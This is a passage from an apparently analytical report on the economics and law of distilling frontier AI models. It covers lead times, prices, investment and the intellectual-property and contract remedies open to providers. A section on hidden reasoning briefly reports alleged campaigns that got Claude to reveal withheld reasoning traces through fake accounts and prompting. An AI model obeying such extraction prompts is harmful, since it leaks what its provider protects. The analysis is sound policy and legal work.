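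The lag can also overstate the lead. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API from 23 October, 12 days before it released the weights, so the lead was 52 days rather than 64 for customers willing to use that service.

These figures give little sign that large-scale copying has steadily shortened the lag. In Raschka's comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. The American providers have complained about Chinese companies, so Meta's short lag suggests that a rich developer can follow closely without the kind of campaign they describe. In the analysis of 17 tests, the gap was smallest around the time of R1, but in Raschka's comparison R1 has the longest lag of the three. Because the estimates disagree about when the gap was narrow, they cannot show what narrowed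 it.

A comparison between countries looks more promising. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind at release, nearly three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, attributes a meaningful share of the Chinese advantage to distillation but does not measure that share. It also credits China's researchers, computing power and strong base models. American companies with the strongest models mostly keep them closed, which by itself would leave the American open-weight field weaker.

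### Why have prices fallen?

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Over the same period, the number of developers of these models rose from 9 to 47. The OECD also found that a model offering the best quality at its price usually keeps that position for only a few months.

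Imitation could have helped lower prices by adding competitors and making small, cheap models more capable. But the cost of running models was falling too. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that productivity in answering queries, meaning output for a given set of inputs, roughly quadrupled during 2024. It attributes almost all of the gain to better technology and very little to weaker providers catching up with the best. This fits poorly with the idea that copying drove prices down, but the method can't completely separate copying from better technology, because distilling a large model into a small one that costs less to run may also look like better technology.

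Some companies also give capable models away as a strategy. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the immediate benefits of releasing a model openly cover less than half of the immediate costs. They conclude that these companies expect to gain later, by using outside developers' work on the released model to improve the next one. A company with that plan would push prices down even if it had never trained on a rival's answers.

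A provider recovers its investment from its margin, which doesn't necessarily fall when its price does. If a provider cuts its price from $10 to $3 per million tokens while its running cost falls from $4 to $1, its margin drops from $6 to $2. It still earns as much as before if customers use three times as many tokens, which is plausible because AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. The OECD warns that this extra use may raise the total cost of using AI even as each token gets cheaper.

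### Does free-riding discourage investment?

Providers and their supporters argue that copying removes the reason to invest. A commentator in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, wrote that Chinese companies turn billions of dollars of American research spending into models they release for free, which undercut American firms wherever customers care most about price. Martens also warns that developers who can copy one another may do less original work, so that the whole field's models eventually get worse.

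Under the recovery condition, a provider that expects rivals to match its model within two months, and little margin afterwards, should not spend $1 billion on one. Investors seemed to believe something like this in January 2025, when the release of R1 wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market. But Martens points out that the large technology companies responded by increasing their spending on computing. According to the OECD, the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 put the figure at $660 billion.

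That is strong evidence against a general collapse in investment, but weaker evidence that copying does no harm. Much of the money goes to data centres that serve customers, which a company needs whether or not it develops its own model. Spending might also have grown faster without imitation, but no published study has estimated the difference.

One reason for the resilience may be that an equally good model does not immediately take the market. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot responded by releasing the weights so that other companies could run the model on their own computers. An open-weight rival can therefore take the market sooner than one that keeps its model closed.

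Lambert gives another reason in Interconnects. Once an open model can do a task, the task becomes very cheap, but the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and many people pay for those. In terms of the recovery condition, a provider loses its margin one task at a time. Answering routine customer emails may earn almost nothing within months, while long programming projects stay profitable for longer. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive work and thinks the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability.

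A provider might also protect its later profit margin if its model improves as more people use it. Google beat Microsoft in search partly because more searches improved its results. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* doubts that this advantage will be as strong for language models. Businesses usually forbid providers to train on their data, and the leading companies have a smaller lead in scale over open-weight rivals than Google had over Microsoft. The essay says programming may be an exception.

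### Fast followers and natural monopoly

Before Chinese models became a worry, some legal scholars and economists feared that AI would have too little competition. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argued that it has features of a *natural monopoly*, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. If *C* is the cost of supplying a given quantity, and two companies would divide the quantity *Q* into *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, the condition is

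*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

A railway is the usual example of a natural monopoly, because a second line along the same route doubles the cost of the track without adding passengers. Narechania and Sitaraman compared training a model to laying the track, and each answer it gives to a passenger's journey.

Goldstein and Salib reply that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. On their figures for OpenAI, one company would spend $1 billion on training and $5 billion on generating answers, or $6 billion in total. Two companies sharing the same customers would together spend $7 billion. One company is still cheaper, so the definition holds in a narrow sense, but $1 billion of duplicated training is unlikely to keep a competitor out of a market worth $13 billion. Goldstein and Salib also note that customers like different models for different purposes and may pay for several.

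They also argue that following is much cheaper than leading. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality halves every eight months, and note that the last bit of quality is very expensive because doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing. By a rough calculation, a $1 billion model would cost about $595 million to match six months later. If doubling performance takes a thousand times the computing, a model 90% as good needs only 35% as much, which reduces the bill to about $210 million. The follower saves almost four fifths of the cost by waiting six months and accepting a slightly worse model, without copying anything.

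As their main historical example, they write that DeepSeek beat GPT-4 at a tenth of the cost a year after GPT-4's release, but DeepSeek's V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. They acknowledge that V3's $5.6 million training cost leaves out research, but argue that once somebody has done that research, others can train a similar model for about that price.

Goldstein and Salib conclude from this that it is best to leave the market alone for now. Patents exist because inventors need a period without competition to earn back what they spent. Goldstein and Salib cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize, for the idea that innovation is greatest when companies face enough competition to keep improving but not so much that they can't profit from it. They suggest that AI may already be near that point, with about four companies earning high profits at the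 frontier for a short time before followers catch up.

Copying plays no part in this argument, but it could undermine the conclusion. Goldstein and Salib assume a lag of about six months. In the hypothetical example, that lag brings the provider $1.2 billion in revenue and a modest profit, while a three-month lag leaves it $400 million short. If copying caused the shorter lag, their reasoning would support some protection against copying. The evidence doesn't show that it does, and most of the pressure they describe would remain even if all copying stopped.

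### Diffusion or investment

Martens treats the same conflict as a dilemma for governments. If companies can learn freely from each other's models, knowledge spreads faster, competition increases and users pay less. But if the developers of the largest models can't recover their costs, they may stop building them, which would also harm the smaller models trained on their output. Economists have long faced this choice with patents. Martens argues that AI makes innovation cheaper, so governments can offer less protection than they once did, though they cannot remove it entirely.

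He also identifies a limit to free-riding. Weak student models learn badly from much stronger teacher models, so an imitator has to keep investing in its own model to benefit from better ones. This limit does little to protect providers, because the companies they accuse of copying already have strong models.

Martens expects developers to protect their margins by selling something harder to copy than a model. For example, Microsoft combines language models with its office software, and Anthropic sells specialised services to businesses. But if European regulators decided that a large company's combined product was an essential gateway, they could require the company to open the product's components to competitors. That would help rivals and make it harder for the developer to pay for its next model.

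Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse a provider's response to competition more formally in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. In their model, a business pays for access to a provider's AI and adapts it for an application, such as a programming assistant. The provider chooses whether to set a high or low price and how open to be, meaning how much information and how many tools it makes public. Openness makes the AI easier to adapt and encourages use. In the second period a cheap rival arrives, and the business can switch. The provider's earlier openness makes switching easier, while the business's experience with the provider's AI makes staying cheaper.

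The table applies their formulas to one of their numerical examples. It shows the provider's total profit, in arbitrary units, from each of the three strategies that can be best for it. The first column shows the strength of the experience effect.

| Experience effect | High price, fully open, customer leaves | High price, less open, customer stays | Low price, fairly open, customer stays |
|---|---|---|---|
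| 0.10 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 |

When experience matters little, the provider earns most by charging a high price and letting the customer leave. When it matters more, the provider restricts openness to keep the customer. When it matters a great deal, the provider earns most by charging a low price, which encourages early use and so gives the customer more to lose by leaving.

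Forcing the provider to be fully open can therefore backfire. In the last row, full openness would make the rival so attractive that the provider would give up keeping the customer and raise its price from 0.5 to 2.5. The quality of the application would fall from 5.1 to 3.1 in the first period and rise from 12.9 to 14.1 in the second. Xu and colleagues call this outcome an "openness trap" when the early loss outweighs the later gain.

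The model does not capture imitation, because the rival arrives in the second period whatever the provider does, nobody pays for research, and buying the provider's answers does not help the rival build anything. An extension lets the rival decide whether to enter, but the rival still cannot learn from the answers. The analysis is useful here mainly because it shows that a provider facing a cheap rival can do things other than cut research, such as lowering its price early to build loyalty or publishing less about its models. A policy that ignores these responses may hurt the customers it was meant to help.

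### Selling the right to distil

If a provider's answers are valuable training material, it could sell them for that purpose. Wildeford notes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Google Cloud and OpenAI already offer customers official ways to distil their models. Sequoia Capital wants providers to go much further and let other developers pay to train competing models.

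Under Sequoia's proposal, leading American companies would sell training rights to verified companies in the United States and allied countries. The sellers would measure and audit the use. They could limit it to particular skills or older models, and exclude sensitive abilities in biology and hacking. Sequoia argues that American developers can already learn from Chinese open-weight models, but not from GPT or Claude, and so depend on China for something that American companies partly invented. Sequoia has a financial interest in the proposal, because venture capital firms like it invest in the kind of company that would buy these rights.

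The recovery condition shows why such a market may be small. In the invented case, a sale that shortened the provider's lead by one month would cost it $150 million. If the answers save each buyer $20 million, the provider would need at least eight buyers to recover that loss, and each would become a competitor. The provider has less to lose by selling rights to an older model, but once an open-weight model matches it, buyers can learn from the open-weight model for free. The rights are easiest to sell after the provider has released a better model and before an open-weight model has matched the old one. On Raschka's figures, that period may last only weeks.

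Some buyers might pay more to avoid depending on Chinese models, which Sequoia regards as a security risk. The proposal would do little to reduce unauthorised copying by Chinese companies, since they could not buy the rights. Sequoia suggests that if providers refuse to sell, the American government could eventually make access a condition of major federal AI contracts.

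## Does the provider own what the imitator takes?

Sequoia Capital wants providers to sell licences to train on their answers. Such a licence is worth buying only if training without one is unlawful. Providers forbid unlicensed training in their terms of service, but those terms bind only the people who agreed to them, and an imitator that buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have agreed to them. A property right would cover that imitator too, because an owner can enforce it without a contract.

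Google has called copying models through their paid services "IP theft", as Jenkins (2026) notes in *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, an article for the legal blog IPKat. But intellectual property is a collection of separate rights, including copyright, patents and trade secrets, and a provider has to meet the conditions of at least one of them.

### Copyright in the answers

Copyright lets the author of an original text, picture or program stop others from copying it. An imitator certainly copies the provider's answers, because it saves every one before training on it. The argument in Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* that distillation copies behaviour and not text applies to the finished student model, not to these saved answers. The provider can use copyright to stop the imitator from saving them only if it holds copyright in them.

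American copyright law requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the courts refused copyright for a picture whose owner said a computer had made it alone. When a customer asks a language model for an essay, nobody at the provider chooses the words, and Sokhansanj concludes that copyright gives the provider no control over them. The older prediction services return answers such as the single word "happy" or a probability of 0.7, which copyright wouldn't cover even if a person had written them.

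The cost of building a model does not give the provider copyright in what an imitator takes. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the US Supreme Court let a publisher copy names and numbers from a telephone company's directory. The court rejected the older theory that hard work alone earns copyright.

A provider could reply that people shaped the answers indirectly, by writing sample answers and deciding which replies to reward. A photographer also relies on a machine and still counts as the author of the picture. But a photographer chooses the scene and the moment, while the provider's staff never see the customer's question. The provider has a stronger claim when an answer repeats a hidden instruction that an employee wrote, and may own that passage, but such passages would make up only a tiny part of what a large imitator collects.

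Providers also usually give customers whatever rights they have in the answers, Jenkins notes. Anthropic's consumer terms do this only for customers who comply with the terms, so an imitator using fake accounts couldn't rely on that transfer. This helps Anthropic only if it had a copyright to begin with, which the terms leave open by transferring its rights "if any".

Ordinary customers may have a better claim than the provider. Saved conversations include their prompts, which can contain long documents or programs they wrote. If SenseTime bought such conversations from a reseller, as Anthropic alleges, some of those customers could in principle sue for the copying of their work.

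### Copyright in what a model can do

Copyright also excludes ideas, methods and systems, which matters for the student model. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026), an essay in the Texas Law Review Online, traces the rule to *Baker v. Selden* (1879). The Supreme Court decided that the author of a book on bookkeeping could stop people from copying the book but not from using its method. Judges later applied the rule to software. Lotus, which made a popular spreadsheet, could not stop Borland from using the same menu commands in a competing program, because the commands were a method of operating the spreadsheet.

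McCabe argues that a model's weights also fall outside copyright, because they let the model make predictions but nobody can read them as expression. On this view, a student model is not an adaptation of the answers it learned from, and copyright would not cover even the exact parameters that Tramèr and colleagues recovered from small models. The argument is weaker for a model that can repeat long passages it has memorised.

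Monash Lens compares distillation to reverse engineering, which means studying a finished product to find out how it works. American courts allowed Accolade to copy Sega's game code temporarily to learn what made a cartridge run on Sega's console, and allowed Connectix to do much the same with Sony's PlayStation. The comparison makes the imitator's case look somewhat stronger than it is, because Accolade needed only a few technical facts and then sold games of its own, whereas an imitator trains on the answers themselves. Still, copyright's exclusion of methods and its requirement of a human author both count against the provider. Philipp (2026), in *From Prompt to Clone*, also concludes that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under current American law, though she thinks intellectual property in AI needs rethinking.

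### The ruling against ROSS Intelligence

The closest decided case concerns a legal search engine. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a competing service that answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million judgments, which are not under copyright.

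ROSS needed training examples, so it hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS therefore got its labelled examples from a competitor's service, much as an imitator does, except that people had made the labels.

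The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS on 29 September 2026 in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the 2,243 headnotes at issue were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's copying was not *fair use*. Fair use is the American exception for some unauthorised copying, and it depends mainly on the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market.

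*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's analysis, sets out the reasoning. ROSS argued that its users never saw the headnotes, because it had used them only in training, but the judges looked at the final product. Westlaw and ROSS both helped people find relevant law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS had taken less than 0.1% of Westlaw's headnotes, but it could have written its questions from the free judgments and used the headnotes only because that was quicker. ROSS also meant to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

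| | ROSS | Imitator of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the copied material | Westlaw's editors | A model, in reply to the imitator's prompts |
| What the new product gives customers | Passages from existing judgments | New text |
| Purpose of the new product | The same as Westlaw's | Usually the same as the provider's |
| Other sources of training material | Free judgments | Annotators, its own model, open-weight models |
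| Effect on the original | Some customers switched | Some customers may switch |

The provider's case would probably fail on the first row, and judges consider fair use only after they have found a copyright. If a judge did reach fair use, the last three rows would help the provider, because an imitator that trains a rival chatbot on Claude's answers would have trouble arguing that its purpose was different or that it had no other material.

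Authors Alliance criticises the ruling in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), and says later in the title that the court got merger wrong. *Merger* is the rule that copyright doesn't cover a statement if there are only a few ways to word the idea. There are few ways to summarise a point of law in one sentence, particularly when editors are told to stay close to the judge's words. If the criticism is right, providers would have even less to claim, because many answers to factual questions can also be worded in only a few ways.

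ROSS had tried to enter Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke Westlaw's rules, and an employee had asked about an account while posing as a lawyer working alone. The judges wrote that this conduct counted against ROSS to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use. ROSS also did not dispute that it was responsible for its contractor's copying. Both points could count against a company that gets a model's answers through resellers and fake accounts, but only if the provider has a right that the company could infringe.

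### Patents

A patent covers an invention, such as a machine or a process, and lets its owner stop others from using it, even if they invented it independently. Monash Lens argues that patents suit AI better than copyright does, because much of a model's value lies in its design and training methods. But a competitor infringes only by doing what the patent's claims describe. According to Jenkins, a provider would probably have to show that the new model's internal design falls within those claims, not just that it behaves similarly.

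Suppose a provider patents a method that halves the computing needed to train a large model, trains a model with it and sells the model's answers. An imitator uses those answers to train an open-weight model in the usual way. Only the provider has used the patented method. If the patent instead covers how the model generates answers, the provider's own computers performed that process too, and the imitator paid for the result.

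A patent on distillation looks more promising, because the imitator carries out that process. Jenkins points out that Google owns such patents and Anthropic does not. A patent limited to the original technique, in which the student matches the teacher's full list of probabilities, would also not cover an imitator that trains only on written answers.

American law also lets a patent owner object to imported goods made with its process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the federal appeals court for patents limited that rule to physical goods and excluded information. That makes it harder for a provider to argue that a student model contains the product of a patented method. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025) the same court held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data cannot be patented.

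A patent application often takes two years or more, while a leading model may stay ahead for only a few months. The provider must also publish the invention in enough detail for other specialists to reproduce it, which would help its rivals. An American patent doesn't cover training in China, and the provider cannot see how a rival trains its models.

### Trade secrets

A *trade secret* is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because competitors don't know it and cannot easily work it out. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act forbids competitors from acquiring one by improper means, which include theft, bribery and misrepresentation, but it allows reverse engineering and independent discovery.

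A provider's weights, training data and internal methods clearly qualify as trade secrets, as Monash Lens notes, but an imitator normally gets only the model's answers, which the provider sells to anyone with an account. Sokhansanj considers this the main weakness of a trade-secret claim. Jenkins also doubts that something thousands of users can see counts as secret.

The provider could point to the fake names and stolen payment cards, which look like misrepresentation. But it has to prove both that the imitator used improper means and that it obtained a secret by them. Someone who subscribes to a newspaper under a false name, for example, has not stolen a trade secret, because the newspaper's contents are not secret. Using a false name might still break other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute on hacking.

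The argument from quantity is stronger, and its best support is *Compulife Software v. Newman*. Compulife kept a database of life-insurance prices and let the public look up individual quotes for free. A competitor used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that collecting so many quotes might be improper even though each one was freely available. In 2024 it upheld the finding that the defendants had misappropriated Compulife's trade secrets. A provider could similarly argue that collecting millions of Claude's answers through fake accounts is improper, even though anyone may ask Claude a question.

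Sokhansanj treats Compulife as the outer limit of this argument, because the case involved a private database and allegations that the defendants had copied software code. The database is the more important difference from copying a language model. Compulife's prices existed before anyone collected them, so each new quote revealed another part of a secret table, whereas a language model writes its answer only when someone asks. An imitator with 100 million answers still has none of the provider's weights, and the student model it trains will have different ones.

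Compulife fits the small models of 2016 better. In the earlier example, three answers were enough to reveal every parameter of the payment-checking model, which the bank had kept secret. The final matrix that Carlini and colleagues recovered from OpenAI's models is similar. A court would still have to decide whether calculating these values from the answers was lawful reverse engineering. With large language models, the provider would have to argue that the model's general ability is the secret, although it advertises that ability and sells the use of it.

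### Does hidden reasoning change the answer?

Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if imitators could obtain a model's full private reasoning, records of an AI agent's steps or the probabilities of individual tokens, but that there was no evidence that they could.

In February Anthropic had already reported that Moonshot was trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. The company's September report described how Moonshot and DeepSeek got Claude to turn stored references back into the full text. On 12 October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new measures had cut the data that imitators harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning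 tokens extracted is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

That number could fall only if imitators had been obtaining reasoning, and after a reduction of 90 to 99 per cent they still get some. If Anthropic's account is right, Sokhansanj's factual premise no longer holds. Anthropic calls the evidence early and is reporting on the success of its own work, but it had little reason to invent the earlier leak, since reporting it amounts to admitting that its protection had failed.

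The traces fit the definition of a trade secret much better than ordinary answers do. They have commercial value, as the s1 experiment with Gemini's traces showed, and Anthropic hides them from customers. It would have to show that its protection was reasonable even though a customer could recover the text by opening a new conversation, but the law doesn't require perfect protection. Traces that a provider once displayed are harder to claim as trade secrets. In 2025 Anthropic showed customers the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models on the American agencies' list of DeepSeek's sources.

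The strength of a trade-secret claim also depends on how each company got the reasoning. On the published facts, Anthropic has a stronger claim against Moonshot and DeepSeek than against Alibaba, although Alibaba's campaign was several times larger than the other two together. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly recovered text that Anthropic had withheld. Alibaba told Claude to write out its reasoning before each answer, and the result was arguably an ordinary answer that any customer could have requested.

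Even a successful claim would cover only the hidden traces. The imitator could still keep the visible answers and might argue that most of its improvement came from them. No American court has yet decided the point. Sokhansanj mentions one lawsuit that treated jailbreaking as trade-secret theft, but the parties settled before a judge considered that claim. Lee, in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, also thinks the legal position depends on how the imitator got access to the model and what limits applied to that access.

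### Europe

European trade-secret law gives much the same result. Jenkins points out that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows some reverse engineering of lawfully acquired products unless a contract restricts it, and sees no obvious reason to treat questions to a public AI service differently. Anthropic's terms prohibit reverse engineering, so the result may depend on whether that clause is valid. An imitator that paid with stolen cards would also struggle to show that its access was lawful.

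The EU also has a database right that seems at first to fit imitation well. The 1996 Database Directive protects anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database, even if the database involved no creativity. The owner can object to someone who takes a substantial part of the contents, or who repeatedly and systematically takes small parts.

In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that money spent on creating data doesn't count toward earning the EU's database right. Only the cost of finding and collecting existing material counts, and a model creates its answers rather than collecting them. A model is also not a collection of separate items that a user can look up. The right belongs only to makers based in the EU. Mistral, a French developer, could at least try to use it, but OpenAI and Anthropic,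 as American companies, generally could not.

### Unfair competition in China and the United States

China has gone furthest towards protecting the model itself. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, the company behind China's version of TikTok, over a filter that turns people into cartoon characters. A competing photo app had used a model with largely the same structure and parameters as Douyin's. The court treated the structure and parameters as a competitive advantage that Douyin had earned through its investment, and protected them under the general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law.

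That case was closer to weight theft than to imitation, because a student model trained on another model's answers ends up with different parameters. The judges' concern for the developer's investment could still support a wider rule, but a revision of the law that took effect in October 2025 is more directly relevant. It bars businesses from using fraud, or bypassing technical protections, to obtain and use data that another business lawfully holds. As written, this describes the alleged campaigns better than any American property right does.

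An American provider would still have to persuade a Chinese court that the answers are its data and that it suffered competitive harm in China, where Anthropic, for example, doesn't sell its service. Chinese copyright law offers the provider less help. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture, but gave it to the person who had written the prompts. Under that approach the imitator might own the answers, because it wrote the prompts.

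The United States once had a similar doctrine for news. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court stopped a news agency from taking a rival's fresh reports and selling them as its own. The doctrine protected the rival's lead time, which model providers also want to protect. Later judges narrowed it to avoid conflict with copyright law. In *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), a federal appeals court limited it to cases where a direct competitor takes time-sensitive information without bearing the cost of gathering it, and where this free-riding would seriously threaten the existence or quality of the original product. Providers would struggle to prove that threat while their revenue and spending on computing are growing so fast.

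### Are the providers being consistent?

Providers trained their models on books, articles and websites, mostly without asking, and defend this as fair use. Jenkins finds it ironic that Anthropic now complains about rivals who learn from its output, since authors and artists have made nearly the same complaint about Anthropic. Sokhansanj adds that providers have benefited from open-source software, published research and their users' data.

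The providers' best reply is that the purpose and the market harm differ in the two cases. A person who wants to read a particular novel won't usually accept a chatbot instead, but a business that pays for one coding model can replace it with another. Two Californian decisions from 2025 give this some support. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge ruled that training on books was fair use, but he let claims over pirated copies continue, which Anthropic later settled. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge found fair use because the plaintiffs had not produced enough evidence of market harm. The ROSS ruling also supports the providers' reply, because the judges objected to a copier that had the same purpose as the original and planned to replace it. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect litigants to test that reasoning almost immediately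 in other AI cases.

The distinction is sound as an argument about fair use, but fair use matters only if there is a copyright to begin with. A novelist has one, which fair use may or may not override, but a provider probably has none in its model's answers, so losing customers gives it no copyright claim. The distinction is also weaker for works that a model can replace, such as programming guides or routine translations. *Kadrey* left much of that question open.

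Some providers might prefer to object that imitators got access through false identities and stolen cards. This is a better argument, but Anthropic itself obtained pirated books. A provider's inconsistency doesn't make an imitator's fraud lawful. It matters more to legislators deciding whether providers deserve protection that authors may not get.

### Should there be a new right in model answers?

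Sokhansanj opposes giving providers a new property right in their models' answers. Such a right would let them control later uses of text they didn't write, and he thinks it would concentrate AI in the few companies with the most computing power and user data. McCabe is concerned that providers already get something similar through contracts, by restricting what customers may learn from a service even where copyright law is designed to leave that knowledge free. He wants judges to look more closely at such clauses before enforcing them.

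The economic case for a right against copying is that it might protect the provider's lead time and so keep investment going. A right lasting a few months and applying only to competing models would fit this argument better than copyright, which lasts for decades. But the published evidence doesn't show that copying has shortened the lead. A lawsuit would also take far longer than a few months, so the right would mostly lead to compensation after the market had changed.

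If providers had rights in their models' answers, those rights would also affect people who had never queried the models. Users post chatbot answers on websites, and developers collect those pages as training data. A small developer training on public text could infringe without knowing it, and would have no reliable way to tell which sentences came from which model.

Europe's database right is a useful precedent, since its supporters also hoped it would encourage investment. The European Commission reviewed the right in 2005 and found its effect on database production unproven.

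## Can contracts, computer-misuse law or new statutes stop it?

Even if copyright, patents and trade secrets don't protect a model's answers, its provider can make customers agree not to train competing models on them. Anyone who opens an account accepts the provider's terms of service, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models. Anthropic's terms also cover other competing products.

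*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) summarises earlier terms for Google's APIs, which banned reverse engineering, building databases from the answers and keeping permanent copies. A customer that saved the answers permanently broke the contract, whatever it did with them. A ban on competing models restricts ordinary customers less but is harder to interpret. Suppose a hospital trains a small model on Claude's answers to sort its own letters and never sells it. Anthropic might say that the hospital would otherwise have paid for Claude, and the hospital would say that it doesn't compete with anyone. Judges tend to read an unclear clause in a standard contract against the company that wrote it. That would help the hospital, but not a company like Moonshot, which sells a general chatbot.

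### Suing for breach of contract

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. An employee who opens an account on a company's behalf usually binds the company, even under a false name. But when an imitator goes through a reseller, the reseller is the one that accepted the provider's terms. To sue the imitator for inducing the reseller to break them, the provider would have to prove that the imitator knew about the terms and wanted the reseller to break them. That looks feasible against a company that paid a reseller for access the provider had refused it. It is harder against one that bought saved conversations, as Anthropic alleges SenseTime did. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, also considers bought conversations harder to stop than direct querying.

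People who find a model's answers on a public website have not agreed to the provider's terms. In 2023 researchers trained a chatbot called Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted to a sharing site. OpenAI's contract was with those users, not with the researchers.

The second obstacle is proving how much money the provider lost through the breach. In *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, Hulse, Newby and colleagues at the American law firm Fenwick say that unauthorised distillation probably does break the terms, but they doubt that a provider could recover its lost profits. In the earlier hypothetical case, a rival that arrived a month early cost the provider $150 million. To recover that, the provider would have to show that the rival would have arrived a month later without the provider's answers. Nobody has published the experiment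 that would settle this for any of the accused companies. The provider could ask for unpaid fees instead, but an imitator that paid for its queries owes none.

A provider could avoid the problem by writing a fixed sum into its terms. The social network X did this in 2024, setting damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who breaks its rules and views more than a million posts in a day. At the same rate, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would cost about $2.3 million, a small amount for a company of Alibaba's size. A much larger sum might fail, because American judges refuse to enforce a fixed payment that is out of proportion to the likely harm.

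The provider may want money less than an injunction, a court order that stops the imitator from using the student model. Judges sometimes grant one for breach of contract when money is not an adequate remedy, but Hulse and colleagues regard an order against a finished model as an open question. They take the same view of an older claim, trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's belongings. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a judge used it to stop a company whose programs visited eBay's website about 100,000 times a day. But the claim usually requires harm to the computers. The usual remedy is an order to stay away from them, and a provider can already keep the imitator out by closing its accounts.

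A provider could win an American judgment against a Chinese company that never appears in court, but it would then have to collect. It could enforce the judgment against whatever the company owns in the United States. Alibaba has something to lose there, since it runs a cloud business in the country and lists its shares in New York, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have much less. Chinese courts have enforced a few American judgments since 2017, but a provider could hardly count on that in a dispute that the Chinese government describes as an attack on its industry.

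### Can a contract replace copyright?

An imitator that did agree to the terms can still argue that federal copyright law overrides them, a defence called *preemption*. Congress decided what copyright covers and what it leaves free, and the Copyright Act cancels state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Contract law is state law, so a contract that forbids copying material the company doesn't own may have no effect.

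In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), X sued a company that collects public web pages in bulk and sells the data. Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, dismissed the claims. The posts belonged to X's users, and X had only a licence to display them. He reasoned that letting X use state law to decide who could copy them would in effect create a private copyright system, which would conflict with the one Congress made. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York had rejected a similar claim by the lyrics website Genius against Google. Genius did not own the lyrics either, and the court decided that Genius was using its contract claim to seek much the same protection as copyright.

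These rulings are a problem for a provider, which probably has no copyright in its model's answers and often gives its customers any rights it does have. But a respected line of cases goes the other way. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a customer bought a telephone directory on disc, ignored a licence that limited him to non-commercial use, and put the listings online. The listings had no copyright under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Feist*. The federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence anyway, because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the person who accepts it.

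The provider's position also differs from X's in two ways. Anyone could read the posts that Bright Data collected, but a provider produces its answers for one customer who has agreed to conditions. The clause also forbids a particular use, training a competitor, rather than copying in general. These differences might be enough to save the clause in a court that follows *ProCD*. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, other judges may find Alsup's ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it, so the result may depend on the judge.

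Competition law is a smaller risk for now. An American company can generally choose its customers and set conditions on what it sells. A clause that forbids customers to compete is riskier for a company that dominates its market, because the clause could keep new rivals out. European law is stricter with dominant companies than American law is. Several companies sell frontier models under similar clauses, and none clearly dominates. An agreement among them to adopt these clauses would be a serious problem, but similar wording alone doesn't prove one.

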